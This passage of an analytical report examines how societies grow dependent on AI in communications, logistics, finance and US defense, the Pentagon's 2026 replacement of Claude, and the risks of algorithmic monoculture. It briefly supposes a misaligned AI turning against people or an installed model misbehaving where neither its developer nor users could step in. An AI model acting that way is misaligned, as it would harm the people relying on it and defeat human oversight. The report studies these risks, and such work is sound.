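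MIRI's other example is a hospital that saves 100 lives a week, adopts AI, and then saves 200. Removing the AI would only return the hospital to a level that people recently accepted, but they would now see it as killing 100 patients a week. The example understates the problem because it assumes that the hospital could still save 100 people a week without AI. If it has let half its doctors go and could save only 60, removing the AI would lead to 140 more deaths a week. Hendrycks and colleagues have this second kind of loss in mind when they write of "irreversible entanglement", in which people's livelihoods depend on automated processes and people no longer have the skills to take over.

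A country can sometimes give up a technology it depends on, so MIRI's conclusion that in practice it is never acceptable to go backwards is too strong. Japan got nearly 30 percent of its electricity from nuclear power before the Fukushima accident in March 2011, and by May 2012 every reactor in the country was off. The country kept functioning as utilities burned more imported gas and oil and people used less electricity, though it paid heavily for the fuel.

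Japan had two advantages, though. Everyone had seen the accident, and the older power stations still worked. MIRI doubts that people will have the first advantage with AI, because experts will still disagree about whether a system is dangerous when the time comes to switch it off. A hospital would probably remove an AI that was visibly killing patients. It would be much less likely to remove one that was saving patients, even if some researchers thought it might turn against people in a few years. The second advantage depends on whether anyone has paid to keep the old systems, which look like waste while the AI works.

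### Resistance and reversals

Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that stories of gradual disempowerment leave out most of what people do when they dislike a technology. In Jedlička's view, Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes the danger grow but none that holds it back. People form opinions about AI, organize, strike and vote. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers broke threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to get rules on AI.

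History only modestly supports this objection. The machine breakers lost, and Jedlička concedes that their direct effect was often short-lived. He also accepts that societies get locked into technologies, as Britain did with its railway gauge, and he expects people whose jobs depend on AI to defend it. AI does face opposition. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) cites a 2026 survey in which 57 percent of Americans opposed a data center in their community, but people can object to a nearby data center and still use AI at work every day.

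Jedlička's more damaging point is that countries will adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules. The European Union regulates it more strictly than the United States does, and China's government tightly controls how companies deploy it. If delegation grows and becomes hard to reverse in each country separately, some could become heavily dependent while others can still manage without AI. The less dependent countries could help their neighbors in a crisis, much as Germany's undamaged towns sent fire crews to the bombed ones.

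Organizations sometimes remove automation that disappoints them. In 2024 McDonald's ended a test of AI order-taking at more than 100 drive-through restaurants. In 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 call-center jobs after introducing an AI voice bot, then reversed the decision the next month and said the jobs were not redundant. These cases are only weak evidence against the claim that delegation becomes hard to reverse, because both companies changed course early, while people who knew the work were still there. A better test would be an organization that gave up an AI ten years after its last experienced employee had left, but AI systems of this kind are too new for that.

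### Depending on AI without depending on one AI

Most of the pressures described so far push people toward AI in general, but the center-of-gravity argument holds only if they depend on one AI, or on a few that would fail together. MIRI grants that most users readily switch when a better model appears, and that switching is getting easier because AI can do the tedious work of converting old data and software.

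Suppose the hospital's present AI lets it save 200 lives a week, a competitor's AI would let it save 190, and without AI it would save 100. Giving up AI altogether would mean saving 100 fewer lives a week, but switching to the competitor would mean saving only 10 fewer, so a director with doubts about the present system could act on them. If the competitor's AI would save only 120, switching would mean saving 80 fewer. The gap between the best system and the next best therefore matters at least as much as how much people use AI overall. MIRI expects companies to keep trying to build a single system that is best at everything, but they may not gain a large or lasting lead.

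According to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*, an opinion piece, the US government barred Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, from government contracts on February 27, 2026, after the company refused to let the government use its AI for domestic surveillance or for weapons beyond human control. Other AI companies, notably OpenAI, quickly stepped in. The government, a large customer, wanted to drop one provider but did not consider giving up AI. Competitors' systems were also working normally at the time. If every customer of a leading provider had to leave in the same week, its competitors might not have enough computing power to take them all.

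### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026 the leaders of AI companies argued publicly about how much people should hand over to AI. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. People who hold this view compare it to self-driving cars, saying that people should drive much less once statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said in a February interview that society would want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI. He had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

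Alexandr Wang, who now leads Meta's AI work and co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Castro reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Altman's colleague Dean Ball had said in an October lecture that people in the industry share an intuition that the handover is inevitable, without agreeing that it is good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). In Teslo's *Handing over humanity* (2026), an employee of a large AI lab says that a handover is not his preferred outcome but that he can see no other.

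That resignation could help cause the handover. Jedlička cites the classic example of a sound bank that fails because its customers expect it to fail and withdraw their money. Managers who are sure AI will soon do all the work have little reason to train people to do it.

Amodei replied on November 25 that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, but Axios stood by its report. He said AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and he distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task. Mills's follow-up, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026), quotes his examples of such tasks: driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software from start to finish. Amodei thinks automation is clearly desirable in many of these cases and will save many lives. He would consider slowing or stopping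 it where it threatens severe job losses, or where AI builds more powerful AI without enough human supervision. He also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products".

Amodei has a point about the slogans, since Meta and OpenAI also build AI to take over more and more work. His distinction matters a great deal for democracy, because a government that uses AI for tasks can still answer to voters. The distinction protects much less against the danger discussed here. In 1931 the power companies had no authority over hospitals or the water supply, but Hoover still could not safely cut the current for two minutes. A government that made every political decision itself, but ran its payments, freight and hospitals on one AI, would likewise be unable to switch that AI off safely.

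## How much of communications, logistics, finance and defense runs through AI

No government yet runs its payments, freight and hospitals on one AI. Parts of finance and communications already run too fast for people to take over, but the software running them is mostly specialized and differs between companies. Many more people use general-purpose models such as Claude and ChatGPT than two years ago, though mainly as assistants. The clearest case of a large institution depending on one such model is the US military, which spent much of 2026 replacing it.

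### A scale of dependence

Four levels describe how far an organization depends on AI for a given function.

1. The AI advises, and people decide and act.
2. The AI acts, but only after a person approves.
3. The AI acts alone, but people could take over if it stopped.
4. The AI acts alone, and nobody could take over in time.

What counts as "in time" depends on the function. Suppose a shipping company needs two days to bring back enough staff to plan its loads by hand. If its customers can wait a week, the company is at level 3. If it carries fresh fish that spoils in a day, it is at level 4, even with the same software and staff. A company can also move up the scale without buying anything, because the two days may become several months once the last planner who knows the manual method retires.

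Level 2 is the hardest to verify, because a person can approve a decision with very little review. A clerk approving 16 decisions in an eight-hour day can spend half an hour on each, but only 30 seconds if there are 960. A person approves every decision in both cases, but in the second the AI is close to acting alone.

The kind of software also matters, because companies often use "AI" for much older technology. *Ordinary automation* follows rules that a person wrote, as a thermostat does. *Machine learning* derives its rules from examples, usually for one narrow job such as spotting stolen credit cards. A *large language model* is a form of machine learning trained on enormous amounts of text. The same model can draft a letter, write software or, with access to tools, carry out a long series of tasks by itself.

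All three can fail in many places at once. But a fraud detector can't turn against anyone, because it only assigns a number to a payment. The misaligned AI in premise 4 would have to be more like a language model with tools. So a sector being at level 4 is weak evidence that a hostile AI would already be in charge of it.

The same distinction matters for regulation. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model may pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Hacker and colleagues object that this could miss smaller systems embedded in critical infrastructure while catching large models that society hardly relies on. They are right if the worry is breakdown, but a threshold that singles out the most powerful models makes more sense if the worry is an AI with goals of its own.

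### Communications

Routers direct internet traffic by rules that engineers wrote, a job people could not do by hand. The protocol that connects the world's networks dates from 1989. Since 2008, mobile phone standards have included "self-organizing" features that let base stations discover their neighbors and share the load. The basic operation of networks is therefore at level 4, but it is ordinary automation, and each operator runs its own systems.

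Operators have added machine learning on top of this, for example to predict faults or to put radio equipment to sleep when few people are calling. Some are trying out language models that let engineers ask about the network in plain English. The TM Forum, an industry association, grades networks from 0 (manual) to 5 (fully autonomous), and China Mobile aimed to reach 4 by 2025. These grades measure how much the software does, not how much worse the network would run without it. For example, if the sleep software fails, the operator can leave the equipment on and pay more for electricity.

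The adoption figures are poor evidence of dependence. In a 2025 survey by Nvidia, which sells AI chips to telecom companies, 97 percent of respondents were adopting or assessing AI. That figure combines companies that have handed their networks over to AI with companies that are only assessing it.

Concentration is much clearer in the equipment. According to the market research firm Dell'Oro, five companies (Huawei, Ericsson, Nokia, ZTE and Samsung) sell more than nine-tenths of the world's mobile radio equipment, and AI features often come with it. Replacing a supplier is slow. When the British government told operators in 2020 to remove Huawei from their 5G networks, it gave them until the end of 2027.

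Social media platforms use machine learning to decide which posts people see. This ranking has a simple fallback, showing the newest posts first, so it isn't a case of level 4 even though no staff could rank billions of posts by hand. Guess and colleagues (2023) tried this fallback with consenting Facebook and Instagram users for three months around the 2020 US election. People spent less time on the platforms, but the platforms still worked. European law requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling users.

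Content moderation would be harder without software. TikTok said in 2025 that automation took down more than 85 percent of the videos removed for breaking its rules. YouTube relied more heavily on software in 2020, when the pandemic kept many of its human reviewers at home. Between April and June it removed 11.4 million videos, nearly twice as many as in the previous quarter. It restored about 160,000 of them after appeals, up from 41,000, and later brought reviewers back into the process. The episode shows that software makes more mistakes on its own, but not how a platform would cope with only human reviewers, which is the case that matters for dependence.

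General-purpose models are now entering the platforms too. Hacker and colleagues treat this as a separate level of systemic risk, in which a platform spreads a model's errors. Their example is Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok produced large numbers of intimate images of people without their consent on Musk's social network X.

Phone calls and text messages don't need a ranking algorithm, so if every recommendation system failed tomorrow, people could still reach each other and governments could still give orders. A ranking system that kept working but hid certain posts might do more harm, because it would affect what people believe is going on.

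### Logistics

UPS's route planner, ORION, often appears in lists of successful AI, though it mainly uses mathematical optimization, which searches for the best solution under rules people have set. UPS says the system saves about 100 million miles of driving a year. Drivers delivered parcels before ORION and could do so again with longer routes and more fuel, so this is level 3 at most.

In mid-2025 Amazon announced that it had deployed its millionth warehouse robot, along with an AI model called DeepFleet that coordinates the robots' movements and, by Amazon's estimate, cuts their travel time by 10 percent. If DeepFleet failed and the robots went back to the older method, trips would take about 11 percent longer (1 / 0.9 = 1.11). A failure of the robots' basic control software, which is older and simpler than DeepFleet, would be a much bigger problem, because the robots carry the shelves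 around a floor that people normally stay off.

Ports have automated less than warehouses. The International Transport Forum counted only about 50 automated container terminals in 2021, a few percent of the world's capacity, and found that they were generally no more productive than others. In the United States, dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts ratified a contract in February 2025 that keeps a ban on full automation until 2030. They wanted to protect their jobs, but the contract also retains people who know how to run the ports.

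A shop that sets its stock reserve based on AI forecasts can run out more often if it has to fall back on a simpler method. Suppose deliveries take four days, and daily sales forecasts are typically off by 20 units with AI and by 30 with a simple average. If the daily errors are independent, the typical error over four days is 40 units with AI (20 × √4) and 60 without it. To run out in only 2 percent of delivery cycles, the shop has to hold about 2.05 times this error in reserve, or 82 units with AI. If the AI fails and the reserve is still 82 units, the shop will run out in about 9 percent of cycles. Raising the reserve to 123 units would bring this back to 2 percent.

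A single shop can easily order extra stock as a fallback. If every shop in the country tried to do so in the same week, suppliers might not have enough. A fallback that works for one company may therefore fail when all of them use it at once.

Nearly all of these numbers come from companies describing their own success, and there is little official data on how long a warehouse or port could run without its software. The industry has many suppliers, and its largest companies often build their own systems, but those systems may still depend on the same cloud services and satellite signals.

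### Finance

Finance has the best data. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed nearly 120 firms for *Artificial Intelligence in UK Financial Services* (2024), and 75 percent already used AI. Of the uses they reported, 55 percent involved some automated decision-making, but only 2 percent were fully autonomous. Firms rated 62 percent of their uses as low in importance to the business and 16 percent as high. Foundation models, which include language models, accounted for 17 percent of uses, so most uses relied on older kinds of AI.

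These figures can understate dependence because they count uses of AI rather than decisions. A bank might have 50 uses of AI, of which only one, or 2 percent, is fully autonomous. If that one screens card payments, it may make more decisions in an hour than people make with the other 49 in a year. The survey is also two years old, and companies have given AI agents many more tasks since then.

Card payments are the clearest case of level 4. Visa has used neural networks to look for fraud since 1993. The check has to finish while the customer waits at the till, so a person couldn't take it over, but a simpler automated system could. If a bank doesn't respond, the card network can decide on its behalf using fixed rules, such as approving small purchases and declining large ones. There would be more fraud and more legitimate purchases would be declined, but people could still buy food. The money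 then moves between banks mostly through ordinary software.

Lending could withstand a longer AI outage. Upstart, an American company that uses machine learning to assess borrowers, reports that about nine in ten loans on its platform go through without human involvement. If its software stopped, borrowers could still go to a bank that employs loan officers. They would wait longer for a decision, but few people need a car loan within an hour.

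The International Monetary Fund's *Global Financial Stability Report* (2024) found that the share of algorithmic trading patent applications with AI content rose from 19 percent in 2017 to more than 50 percent every year since 2020. Patents only show what companies hope to do, but the report also found that AI-driven exchange-traded funds replaced their holdings about once a month, while ordinary actively managed ones took more than a year. The fastest trading is at level 4, because people can't trade in millionths of a second.

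A stock market can stop, unlike a hospital or a power grid. American exchanges halt trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 index falls 7 percent, which happened four times in March 2020. They closed for four trading days after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

In the British survey, firms had developed about two-thirds of their AI uses themselves. The top three model suppliers made up 44 percent of the outside suppliers that firms named, up from 18 percent in 2022. That share has risen quickly, but firms are still far from all using one model. In *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025), the Financial Stability Board, which brings together the financial authorities of major economies, reported that most authorities were at an early stage of monitoring AI and lacked comparable data. So even in finance, the best-measured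 sector, nobody can say how many large banks would be in trouble if a particular model stopped working.

### Defense

Armed forces reached level 4 decades ago in a few narrow tasks. The Phalanx gun, which the US Navy has used since 1980, can detect an incoming missile and fire at it without waiting for a sailor's command. It is ordinary automation, and a failure in one ship's gun does not affect the guns on other ships.

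AI is now spreading into military command. The Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, combines drone video, satellite images, troop records and supply data so that commanders can see them together. It grew out of Project Maven, which began in 2017 as an effort to find objects in drone footage with machine learning. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the system is becoming central to a plan to merge the US military's many separate command systems. The Marine Corps opened it to all levels of the service on October 1, 2026. NATO bought a version for its own command in 2025.

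*More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that the number of users grew from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 in September. The Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said Maven had helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during its war with Iran. That is an average of about 342 targets a day.

The US military says people make the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. This puts Maven at level 2, provided that those people have enough time and information to disagree. Annett and Giordano, researchers at the National Defense University, argue in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (2026) that AI still influences these decisions, because it filters the information commanders receive and so shapes the options they choose from.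 For example, a general choosing among three targets does not see the ones the software left out. Their essay is an opinion piece, and neither it nor the claim that people are in control is supported by measurements.

Going back to targeting without AI would be hard. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024) describes an Army unit in which about 20 people using Maven matched the work of a targeting cell of roughly 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. If an army staffed at that level lost Maven during a 38-day campaign, it could not find and train another 1,980 people in time. It could still fight, but it would have to attack far fewer targets.

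The military is also retiring the systems it might have gone back to if Maven failed. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports Stanley's statement that Maven replaced "six, eight, ten" earlier systems. In *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026), he says Maven also supports logistics, readiness and budgeting. But he told Harper's conference audience that the department was not yet good at connecting its supply chains all the way back to procurement. For now, a failure of Maven would hurt targeting much more than the delivery of fuel and spare parts.

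Most military staff use a simpler form of AI, the chatbots for unclassified work on GenAI.mil, a website for more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. GenAI.mil is at level 1. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), one official complained that 20 minutes with Claude at home accomplished as much as four hours on government systems, because the official couldn't build agents or connect GenAI.mil to email. Another official won't look at a subordinate's work unless it has been through AI at least once. Requirements like that could increase dependence on AI faster than the quality of the software would.

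All of this concerns the United States and its allies. Even a complete failure of Maven would not affect most of the world's armies. China's military doesn't use it, and Chinese procurement notices name DeepSeek and other Chinese models. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

### Replacing one model

The Pentagon discovered its dependence on Claude by accident. After American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, Anthropic asked Palantir whether its AI had played a part. Anthropic considers the question routine, but Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, took it as a sign that the company might cut off access. In *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026), Michael recalls worrying that the software might go down or refuse an instruction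 during the next operation, with no alternative in place.

At the time, Claude was the only model available in the military's classified systems, while three competitors were available in unclassified ones, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). This was partly because approval is slow, as Anthropic obtained its top secret clearance only after 18 months of vetting. Quality also mattered, and one official told Axios in *Exclusive: Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) that the other companies were "just behind" in specialized government uses.

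Anthropic would not lift its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and on February 24 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to designate the company a risk to the military's supply chain. He warned that he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without those limits. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) points out that the first threat implied Anthropic was a danger to national security, while the second implied it was essential to it. The military could easily hold both views if it depended on a supplier it distrusted.

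On February 27, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to phase out Anthropic's products within six months. OpenAI announced a deal the same day to replace Claude in classified systems, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Installing the replacement took much longer. In mid-March, Stanley said it would be more than a month before the military could start moving its Iran operations to another model, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

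According to a Reuters report in Air Force Times (2026), Palantir had built many of Maven's workflows (automated series of tasks) with Anthropic's programming tool and had to rebuild some of its software. Developers stood to lose agents they had made to search large amounts of data. The head of one government contractor said certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months. Some staff went back to searching data by hand in Excel. Others deliberately moved slowly, hoping the two sides would settle. Meanwhile, the military kept using Claude in the war.

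On September 10, 28 weeks after the president's order, Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other models, and that the work on Maven had moved "months ago". He expected to finish by the end of the month. He said Maven users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok much faster, though a contractor had complained in March that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Michael ran the transition, so he had every reason to call it a success. But even if the true figure was somewhat lower than 90 percent, the military replaced a deeply embedded model in well under a year. This counts against the claim that dependence on one model is practically irreversible.

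The conditions were unusually good, though, because Claude kept working throughout and several competitors were eager to take over. If Claude had suddenly stopped on the first day of the 38-day campaign, a transition that took more than a month to begin would not have helped until the campaign was nearly over. Other customers had less warning when the government made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026.

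On the three questions about centers of gravity, losing Claude would have affected many systems at once, and substitutes existed, but repair took longer than the war. Michael himself later called it a mistake to be "solely reliant on one model", whichever company made it. The Pentagon now buys from several companies, and in August it added ChatGPT and Grok to GenAI.mil, alongside Google's Gemini. An official said the aim was to avoid being locked in to one vendor (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

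Yet the military became more dependent on Palantir over the same months. Several models can now do the work that Claude did inside Maven, but no comparable platform is ready to replace Maven, which gained 50,000 users while taking over from older systems. Having several models doesn't help much if commanders use all of them through one platform.

The court case also showed that Anthropic could not have switched Claude off. Michael had feared that someone at the company might "poison the model". The district court found that Anthropic has no access to the model once the military has installed it, can't see how the military uses it, and has no technical means to enforce its own restrictions. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI whose workings are hard to inspect. These findings are reassuring about sabotage by the company, but they also mean that if the installed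 model were misaligned and began to behave badly, Anthropic could neither notice nor step in, and the military would have to catch the problem alone.

The legal dispute was still open in late 2026. The district court ruled against the government in August, but an appeals court upheld the exclusion in a separate case in September (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). In October, 17 former officials asked the appeals court to reconsider (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*, 2026).

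### Adoption and providers across the economy

A quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune (2026) reported in December in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. Among computing and publishing firms, the share is above 60 percent. The overall share was 3.7 percent in September 2023, but part of the rise comes from a broader survey question the Bureau introduced in late 2025. In the European Union, 20 percent of businesses with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5 percent a year earlier, according to Eurostat, its statistics office.

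Three-quarters of American businesses still report in a survey that they manage without AI. This is good evidence that the whole economy doesn't yet depend on it, but weaker evidence about the sectors that hold a society together. The survey counts a florist who writes advertisements with ChatGPT and a bank that screens every payment with AI as one business each. A florist who doesn't use AI may also depend on it indirectly, because customers pay by card.

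*The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (Menlo Ventures, 2025) estimated that Anthropic received 40 percent of what businesses spent on access to language models, OpenAI 27 percent and Google 21 percent. These are the most quoted market shares for general-purpose models, but they need some caution because Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, the company it ranks first. If they are roughly right, the market is very concentrated. American antitrust agencies consider a market highly concentrated when the squares of all companies' percentage shares add up to more than 1,800, and these three companies alone come to 2,770 (40² + 27² + 21²).

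The companies are also less separate than they look. The Competition and Markets Authority, a British regulator, found in 2024 that Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia were involved in more than 90 partnerships and investments in the market for foundation models. Even so, having three large providers is very different from having one, since the Pentagon could leave Claude only because the others existed.

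The table gives each sector's highest level in ordinary use today, along with what would replace the AI if it failed.

| Sector | Position on the scale | Independent suppliers | Known fallback | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communications: networks | 4 for routing, which is ordinary automation; up to 3 for newer AI | Five main makers of mobile radio equipment; each operator runs its own network | Older rules and manual settings, at higher cost | Weak on AI; mostly vendors and industry groups |
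| Communications: social platforms | 4 for ranking; 3 to 4 for moderation | Each large platform builds its own | Newest posts first; human reviewers for only part of the content | Good on ranking (an experiment); company figures on moderation |
| Logistics | 2 to 3 for routes and inventory; 4 in some robotic warehouses, mainly through ordinary automation | Many, with no official count | Manual planning, longer routes and larger stocks | Weak; mostly companies' own figures |
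| Finance: payments and fraud checks | 4 | Several; top three named 44 percent of the time among outside model suppliers in UK finance | Fixed rules, with more fraud and more refused payments | Fair; official survey, but from 2024 |
| Finance: trading and credit | 4 for the fastest trading; 3 for automated lending | Many firms with their own systems | Halting the market; loan officers | Fair; official bodies, with gaps in the data |
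| Defense: US command and targeting | 2 officially; closer to 3 if reviewers lack time | One for the Maven platform; several for the models inside it | Larger staffs and slower targeting | Mixed; court findings on Claude, officials' statements on Maven |
| Defense: US office work | 1 | Three on GenAI.mil | Doing the work without AI | Fair; official announcements and press interviews |

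## Monoculture: similar models that make the same mistakes

When the Pentagon lost trust in Claude's provider, it could replace Claude with other companies' models. Having a second provider helps much less against wrong answers if both providers' models tend to make the same mistakes.

Suppose five institutions use AI to decide the same kind of case, and each gets 10 percent of cases wrong. As with the ten ports described earlier, sharing a model doesn't change the expected number of errors, which is 0.5 (5 × 0.1) for a case that reaches all five. But the chance that all five get it wrong is 10 percent with a shared model and only 0.001 percent (0.1⁵) with independent ones. At one such case a day, all five would get the same case wrong about once every ten days with a shared model, compared with about once every 274 years with independent models.

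Sharing a model also has an advantage, because the errors fall on the same cases and leave more cases with none. The chance that all five institutions get a case right is 90 percent with the shared model and 59 percent (0.9⁵) with independent ones. Which arrangement is better depends on whether the institutions can cover for each other. If every error costs $1 million regardless of the others, the average loss is $500,000 per case either way. But if the institutions are banks and payments fail at only one, many customers can use another bank's card. A failure at all five would do far more than five times the damage of a failure at one.

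Real models usually fall between identical and independent, and even a little overlap in their errors removes most of the protection of using several. If five models each err in 10 percent of cases, and 1 percent of each model's errors fall on cases that all five get wrong, then all five fail together in about 0.1 percent of cases. That is 100 times the rate for independent models.

### From crops to software

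In 1970 a fungus destroyed about 15 percent of the corn crop in the United States. Farmers had bought many different hybrids from many companies, but most of the hybrids shared an inherited trait that stopped the plants from producing pollen. Seed companies liked the trait because it saved them from paying workers to remove the tassels by hand, but it also made the plants vulnerable to a new strain of the fungus. To recover, the companies had to go back to removing tassels by hand, which people still knew how to do. Within about two years farmers had enough resistant seed again.

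Computer security experts borrowed the comparison. In 2003 Daniel Geer and six colleagues argued in *CyberInsecurity: The Cost of Monopoly* that Microsoft's dominance was a security risk, because one flaw could expose most of the world's computers. The trade association that published the report included competitors of Microsoft, but the worry was reasonable. That January, a worm exploiting a flaw in Microsoft's database software had infected more than 90 percent of the vulnerable machines within about ten minutes.

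The comparison with AI is imperfect. A fungus has to travel from field to field, and a worm from computer to computer, so quarantine can slow them down. Two banks that use the same model can make the same mistake without any contact between them, so isolating them from each other wouldn't help. But a wrong answer at one bank doesn't spread to the other, which makes the mistake only if it also gets a case that triggers it.

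### How a better algorithm can make hiring worse

Crop failures and computer worms need a shock, such as a new fungus, but *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that sharing an algorithm can do harm without one. In its model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same group of candidates.

1. Each candidate has a true value, which the firms can't see.
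2. Each firm chooses how to rank the candidates. It can use its own recruiters, whose mistakes are independent of the other firm's, or an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking.
3. The firms hire in a random order, and each takes the highest candidate on its list who is still available.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows what can go wrong. Suppose one candidate is outstanding and the rest are ordinary. Each firm's recruiters recognize the outstanding candidate 60 percent of the time, and the algorithm 80 percent of the time. If a firm's chosen method misses this candidate, it ranks them too low for the firm to hire them. The table gives a firm's chance of hiring the outstanding candidate, averaged over the cases where it hires first and where it hires second.

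| | Other firm uses its recruiters | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its recruiters | 42% | 36% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 56% | 40% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other firm does, so both adopt it. Each then has a 40 percent chance of hiring the outstanding candidate, compared with 42 percent if both had kept their recruiters. With two sets of recruiters, one of the firms hires the candidate 84 percent of the time (1 − 0.4²), because the second firm may notice a person the first one missed. With a shared algorithm, the second firm misses everyone the first one missed, so one of them hires the candidate 80 percent of the time.

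The harm occurs only if the algorithm is moderately better than the recruiters. In this example, once the algorithm's accuracy exceeds 75 percent, each firm prefers it whatever the other does, but both end up worse off for adopting it until its accuracy exceeds 84 percent. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can slow down every driver because each has a reason to take it.

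They prove that the paradox can arise at any level of human accuracy if two conditions hold. First, a firm hiring second does better with an independent, equally accurate ranking than with the next name on the ranking its competitor used. Second, better candidates remain for that firm when its competitor ranks less accurately. Both conditions hold in several standard ranking models, but not all. In one well-known model, a second independent ranking is worth no more than reusing the first, and monoculture does no harm.

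The losses in their examples are also small. With three candidates and one common assumption about errors, the firms can end up about 4 percent worse off than with their own recruiters. In an example with three firms, each gets a value of 0.551 instead of 0.552. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts an upper limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there doesn't seem to be a grave risk. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) finds that firms can avoid much of the harm if they consider whom their competitors are likely to pursue instead of simply following the shared ranking.

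The model is weak evidence that monoculture does great damage, but better evidence of why institutions end up with it. Each firm in the example chooses sensibly, and neither has a reason to consider how its separate judgment benefits the other. Kleinberg and Raghavan add that such losses could be hard to notice because nothing stops working.

### A defense of monoculture

Manish Raghavan later wrote a skeptical paper on the same subject with the philosopher Brian Hedden. Much of it concerns the fear that people will be shut out of every job because every employer uses the same software. Hedden and Raghavan reply that rejection by one firm doesn't imply rejection by the next, even if both use the same ranking, because the person the first firm hired is no longer available. With three candidates, two jobs and random rankings, any given candidate has a one-third chance of ending up jobless,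 whether the firms share a ranking (2 of 6 possible rankings) or use separate ones (12 of 36 possible pairs).

They also think monoculture might encourage people to game the system, since one trick would work everywhere. They don't consider this objection decisive, because people can also game an algorithm that only one employer uses. They see a practical benefit in sharing an algorithm, since a bias is easier to find and remove when every decision comes from the same one. Similarly, if five hospitals used the same faulty model, one correction could fix all five.

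Their defense of monoculture in hiring is convincing, but they concede a point that matters more outside hiring. If every firm hired anyone who scored above a fixed threshold, a person would be more likely to find work when the firms used different algorithms, because one high score would be enough. They set this case aside because it assumes the number of jobs can grow. But backup systems work this way. A hospital with two independent ways to check a prescription is safe if either one catches the error.

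Hedden and Raghavan take more seriously the objection to monoculture that several different algorithms of equal quality contain more information than one. They answer that a single "ensemble" combining the algorithms could be given to everyone and would perform at least as well, though they admit that this may not be practical. An ensemble also helps only if its algorithms make different mistakes.

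### Why separate models might err alike

In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) proposed the component-sharing hypothesis, which is that systems that share data or a base model more often fail the same people. To test it, they divided the rate at which all the systems fail the same person by the rate expected if failures were independent. A score of 1 means no extra overlap. The five institutions with one model would score 10,000 (10 percent divided by 0.001 percent).

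In one set of experiments, models learned to predict several things about each person, such as whether the person had a job or health insurance. Some groups of models learned from exactly the same people's records, and others learned from separate samples of the same population. Models trained on the same records were generally wrong about the same people more often, although there were exceptions. Average error rates were almost identical in both cases, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the difference.

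The results for shared base models were mixed. When Bommasani and colleagues trained models to recognize earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities, the mistakes of models trained from scratch overlapped more than those of models built on the same large image model, contrary to their prediction. They suspect that the large model had been trained on a much wider range of pictures, which kept the models built on it from learning the quirks of the celebrity photographs. If so, a shared base model can make systems more varied when the alternative is for everyone to train on the same narrow dataset. In the text experiments, mistakes overlapped most among the models that changed the shared base model least, as predicted.

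*Monoculture Robust Learning* explains why shared data can be so hard to compensate for. Suppose one person in 1,000 belongs to an unusual group, and a company collects 1,000 random records. There is a 37 percent chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) that the records include nobody from the group, in which case every model trained on them may misjudge the group's members. With 5,000 records, that chance falls to 0.7 percent. Training more models on the same records helps only when the errors come from chance events during training rather than a gap in the data.

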